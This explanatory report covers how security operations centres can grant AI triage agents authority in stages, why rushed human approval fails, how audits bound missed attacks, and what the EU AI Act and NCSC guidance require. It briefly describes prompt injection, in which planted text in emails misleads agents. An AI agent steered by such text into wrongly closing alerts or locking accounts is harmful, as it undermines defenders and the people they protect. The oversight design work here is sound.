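Analysts fall for misleading emails too, but ten analysts are unlikely to make the same mistake at the same time. The best protection is to enforce the agent's permissions with software outside the model, because injected text can change the model's output but not its permissions. The university SOC's read-only Companion, for example, might have written a misleading draft but could not have locked an account. A SOC loses some of that protection when it lets its agent act, and it can't measure how much by testing the agent on ordinary past alerts.

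The guidance also suggests requiring several agents to agree before an action is taken, according to the law firm Reed Smith. Suppose two agents each propose disconnection for 5 per cent of harmless alerts and 95 per cent of attacks. If their errors are unrelated, both will propose it for only 0.25 per cent of harmless alerts, but also for only about 90 per cent of attacks. Their errors are likely to be related if they run on the same model and read the same planted text.

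### When approval is only a click

Human approval can guard against these mistakes only if the person has time to think. At ten minutes each, the 509 flagged alerts in the example take about 85 hours a day, or nearly 11 eight-hour shifts. A smaller team has less time for each one:

| Analysts working eight hours | Time per flagged alert |
|---|---|
| 11 | 10.4 minutes |
| 9 | 8.5 minutes |
| 5 | 4.7 minutes |
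| 3 | 2.8 minutes |
| 1 | 57 seconds |

These times assume that the analysts do nothing else. With three analysts, each has under three minutes per proposal to read the evidence, think of another explanation and decide, so they will probably approve most proposals without properly reviewing them. Waiting for approval still delays the SOC's response, and the ticket lists an analyst as the approver even though they didn't really make the decision.

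A team of three would do better to review fewer alerts, but review them properly. It has time for 144 ten-minute reviews a day, which it could spend on the proposals that would do the most harm if they were wrong. The AI could handle the other 365 alone, subject to an audit. This would reduce the SOC's oversight of those 365 less than it might seem, because nobody had time to review them properly before.

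### Green's argument against relying on oversight

In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2021), Ben Green, who studies algorithmic fairness at the University of Michigan, surveyed 41 policies that require a person to oversee a government algorithm. The policies assume that people can do this effectively. Green argued that the evidence suggests they can't, and that the policies therefore create a false sense of security about flawed algorithms and let agencies and vendors avoid responsibility for the harm those algorithms cause. Green proposed institutional oversight instead. Before using an algorithm, an agency would have to justify it, show evidence that any human oversight works, and submit its case to democratic review.

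Time pressure is part of the problem. Human overseers are often "on a tight schedule" with many cases to review, according to Green, quoted by Hindi (2025) in *Green*.

The argument concerns government decisions, in which people may disagree about the right answer. A SOC can more easily plant errors with known answers and count how many its analysts catch. Analysts in Bono's phishing trial caught about half, which suggests that people can oversee a triage agent to some extent, although those who judged every email did worse than the agent alone. Whatever its own results, a SOC can adopt the most useful part of Green's proposal, which is to require anyone who offers human approval as a safeguard to show that the approvers catch errors.

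The EU's AI Act requires human oversight of high-risk systems but explicitly acknowledges one weakness of such oversight, automation bias. It makes providers, the companies that supply AI systems, responsible for enabling overseers to be aware of the bias. Laux and Ruschemeier (2025) question whether awareness is enough, since design and working conditions also cause the bias. Their doubt seems justified, because knowing the agent's error rates did not stop Bono's analysts from over-relying on it. In IAPP's *EU AI Act shines light on human oversight needs*, another specialist complains that too many people treat human oversight as "a panacea".

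Green's argument also affects the claim that a person should be answerable for each decision. In a team of three, each analyst would approve about 170 proposals a day and could hardly explain them all afterwards. A named manager who sets the AI's permissions, reads the audits and can withdraw its authority may be more answerable than those analysts, even without seeing individual cases. The NCSC's interim guidance of August 2026 recommends making named people or groups responsible for what agents do, according to the technology news site DIGIT. Such a manager couldn't explain from memory why the AI closed a particular alert, so the SOC would have to keep the evidence for every case.

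### Four stages of authority

A SOC can give an AI more authority gradually. The Australian Signals Directorate (2026) advises organisations to deploy agents incrementally and limit them to low-risk tasks. One way to do this is in four stages:

| Stage | What the AI does | What people do | Conditions for moving up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Silent running | Records what it would have done | Work as usual without seeing its verdicts | It catches planted attacks, and its errors would have cost no more than the team's |
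| Suggestion | Proposes a verdict and an action | Decide each case | Analysts' changes no longer improve the results |
| Action with a veto | Announces an action, waits, then acts | Stop it if it looks wrong | Analysts veto few real actions but most planted wrong ones, and drills show that they can reverse each action |
| Action with later audit | Acts at once | Review a sample afterwards | None, but it keeps this authority only while it passes the audits |

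Each combination of alert and action should move through the stages separately. The AI might quarantine phishing emails without approval but only suggest disabling an administrator's account. Some actions may never get beyond suggestion. Others, such as isolating a laptop with ransomware, might skip the veto stage because the ransomware could do too much damage during the wait.

Silent running gives the team an independent comparison, since the AI's verdicts can't influence the analysts. It should last long enough to include monthly events such as payroll. A senior analyst still has to investigate the disagreements.

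If nobody responds, an action that needs approval doesn't happen, while one that is only subject to a veto goes ahead. The NCSC distinguishes between people "in the loop", who approve actions first, and people "on the loop", who watch and can intervene. When nobody is on shift, a five-minute veto window only delays a fully automated action by five minutes. The log should therefore record whether anyone examined each action.

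The team should decide in advance what will move the AI back a stage, for example:

- a missed attack that causes real damage, or a fall in the share of planted attacks it catches;
- a new model, a changed prompt or a new tool;
- a major change in the organisation's own systems, such as a merger;
- signs that an attacker has influenced the agent's output;
- an audit that the team has fallen behind on.

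Any analyst on shift should be able to suspend the AI's authority, but only its named owner should be able to restore it. After a model change, the team can rerun its saved alerts and then repeat a shorter period of silent running. The SOC also needs enough analysts to take the work back. If it has cut its team from eleven to three and returns the AI to "suggestion", those three will go back to clicking "approve" without reviewing each action.

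### What a clean audit can prove

Missed attacks are much harder to audit than mistaken shutdowns. Suppose a team reviews n randomly chosen alerts that the AI closed and finds no attacks. If q is the true share of attacks among closed alerts, the chance of such a clean sample is (1 − q)ⁿ. Setting this equal to 5 per cent gives the upper limit on q at 95 per cent confidence, which is approximately

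q = 3/n.

A clean sample of 3,000 therefore puts q below about 0.1 per cent. Reviewing the sample takes 500 hours at ten minutes an alert, and costs $30,000 at the earlier rate of $60 an hour. The example SOC closes about 9,500 alerts a day, and 0.1 per cent of those would be nine or ten attacks. Only ten attacks arrive each day, so the audit can barely rule out an AI that misses nearly all of them.

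The AI in the example misses one attack every two days, which makes q about 0.005 per cent. To confirm that q is no higher, the team would need about 57,000 reviews without finding an attack. That would take 9,500 hours, more than a year's work for five analysts. Even an AI that exactly met this standard would pass only 5 per cent of the time, because a sample that large would contain about three missed attacks on average. To have an 80 per cent chance of passing, the AI could miss only about one-thirteenth as many attacks. All these figures assume that the reviewers recognise every attack they see.

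Planted attacks provide much more information for the effort. Suppose the team replays 300 known attacks and the AI wrongly closes 15 of them. Its miss rate is 5 per cent, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of about 3 to 8 per cent. If real attacks are similar and ten arrive each day, the AI misses about 0.3 to 0.8 a day.

However, the team can plant only attacks that somebody has thought of, and the model may have learned about well-known ones in training. Random audits can reveal attacks nobody anticipated, so the SOC needs both planted attacks and audits. It can also focus its audits where misses are most likely. In the earlier example, all the missed attacks were among 190 closed alerts a day about unfamiliar activity, where q is about 0.26 per cent. Reviewing about 1,140 such alerts without finding a missed attack would take 190 hours and would show that the AI was doing better than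 that.

### What law and official guidance require

The best-known legal requirement is Article 14 of the AI Act, which applies to high-risk systems. The European Commission's *Article 14* gives the text as of 27 July 2026. Providers must design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. Overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, monitor it, interpret its output correctly and remain aware of automation bias. They must also be able to override its output and stop it safely. Oversight measures must suit the system's risks, autonomy and context of use.

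Article 14 doesn't generally require a person to approve each decision, but for remote biometric identification, such as recognising faces in a crowd, two people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, with some exemptions for policing and border control. Other high-risk systems could act alone if people could still oversee and stop them effectively. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 14*, these duties will apply from 2 December 2027 to the high-risk uses listed in Annex III of the Act, and from 2 August 2028 to systems covered by Annex I, which concerns regulated products.

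Most SOC tools probably fall outside Article 14. Annex III's high-risk list includes safety components of critical infrastructure, such as electricity, water and critical digital infrastructure. But under recital 55, components intended solely for cybersecurity don't count as safety components. Recitals aren't binding, though courts use them to interpret the law. A triage agent is therefore unlikely to be high-risk just because it protects a power company.

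A SOC should take legal advice if its agent also operates physical equipment or scores employees as possible insider threats. An agent that closes valves, for instance, may no longer be solely a cybersecurity tool. Annex III also covers some AI that employers use to monitor and evaluate workers, which might include an agent that scores employees.

Official guidance from the Australian Signals Directorate and its partners is stricter than Article 14 in one respect. It advises organisations to use agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks, and never to give them broad access to sensitive data or critical systems. Taken literally, this would exclude many triage agents, which need to search emails, sign-in records and logs from important machines. A SOC could still follow the intent of this advice by giving each agent read-only access to the records that one type of alert requires, and adding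 permission to act only when the evidence supports it.

*NCSC Urges Stronger Controls for Agentic AI Systems* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that the NCSC advised in August deciding first how much autonomy a task needs. The agency helped write the guidance on low-risk tasks in May and announced Cyber Shield in July, so it evidently expects agents to take on riskier work eventually. It has yet to publish its formal guidance on agents, and for now each SOC has to decide for itself how many missed attacks and mistaken shutdowns it will accept from an AI that acts alone.
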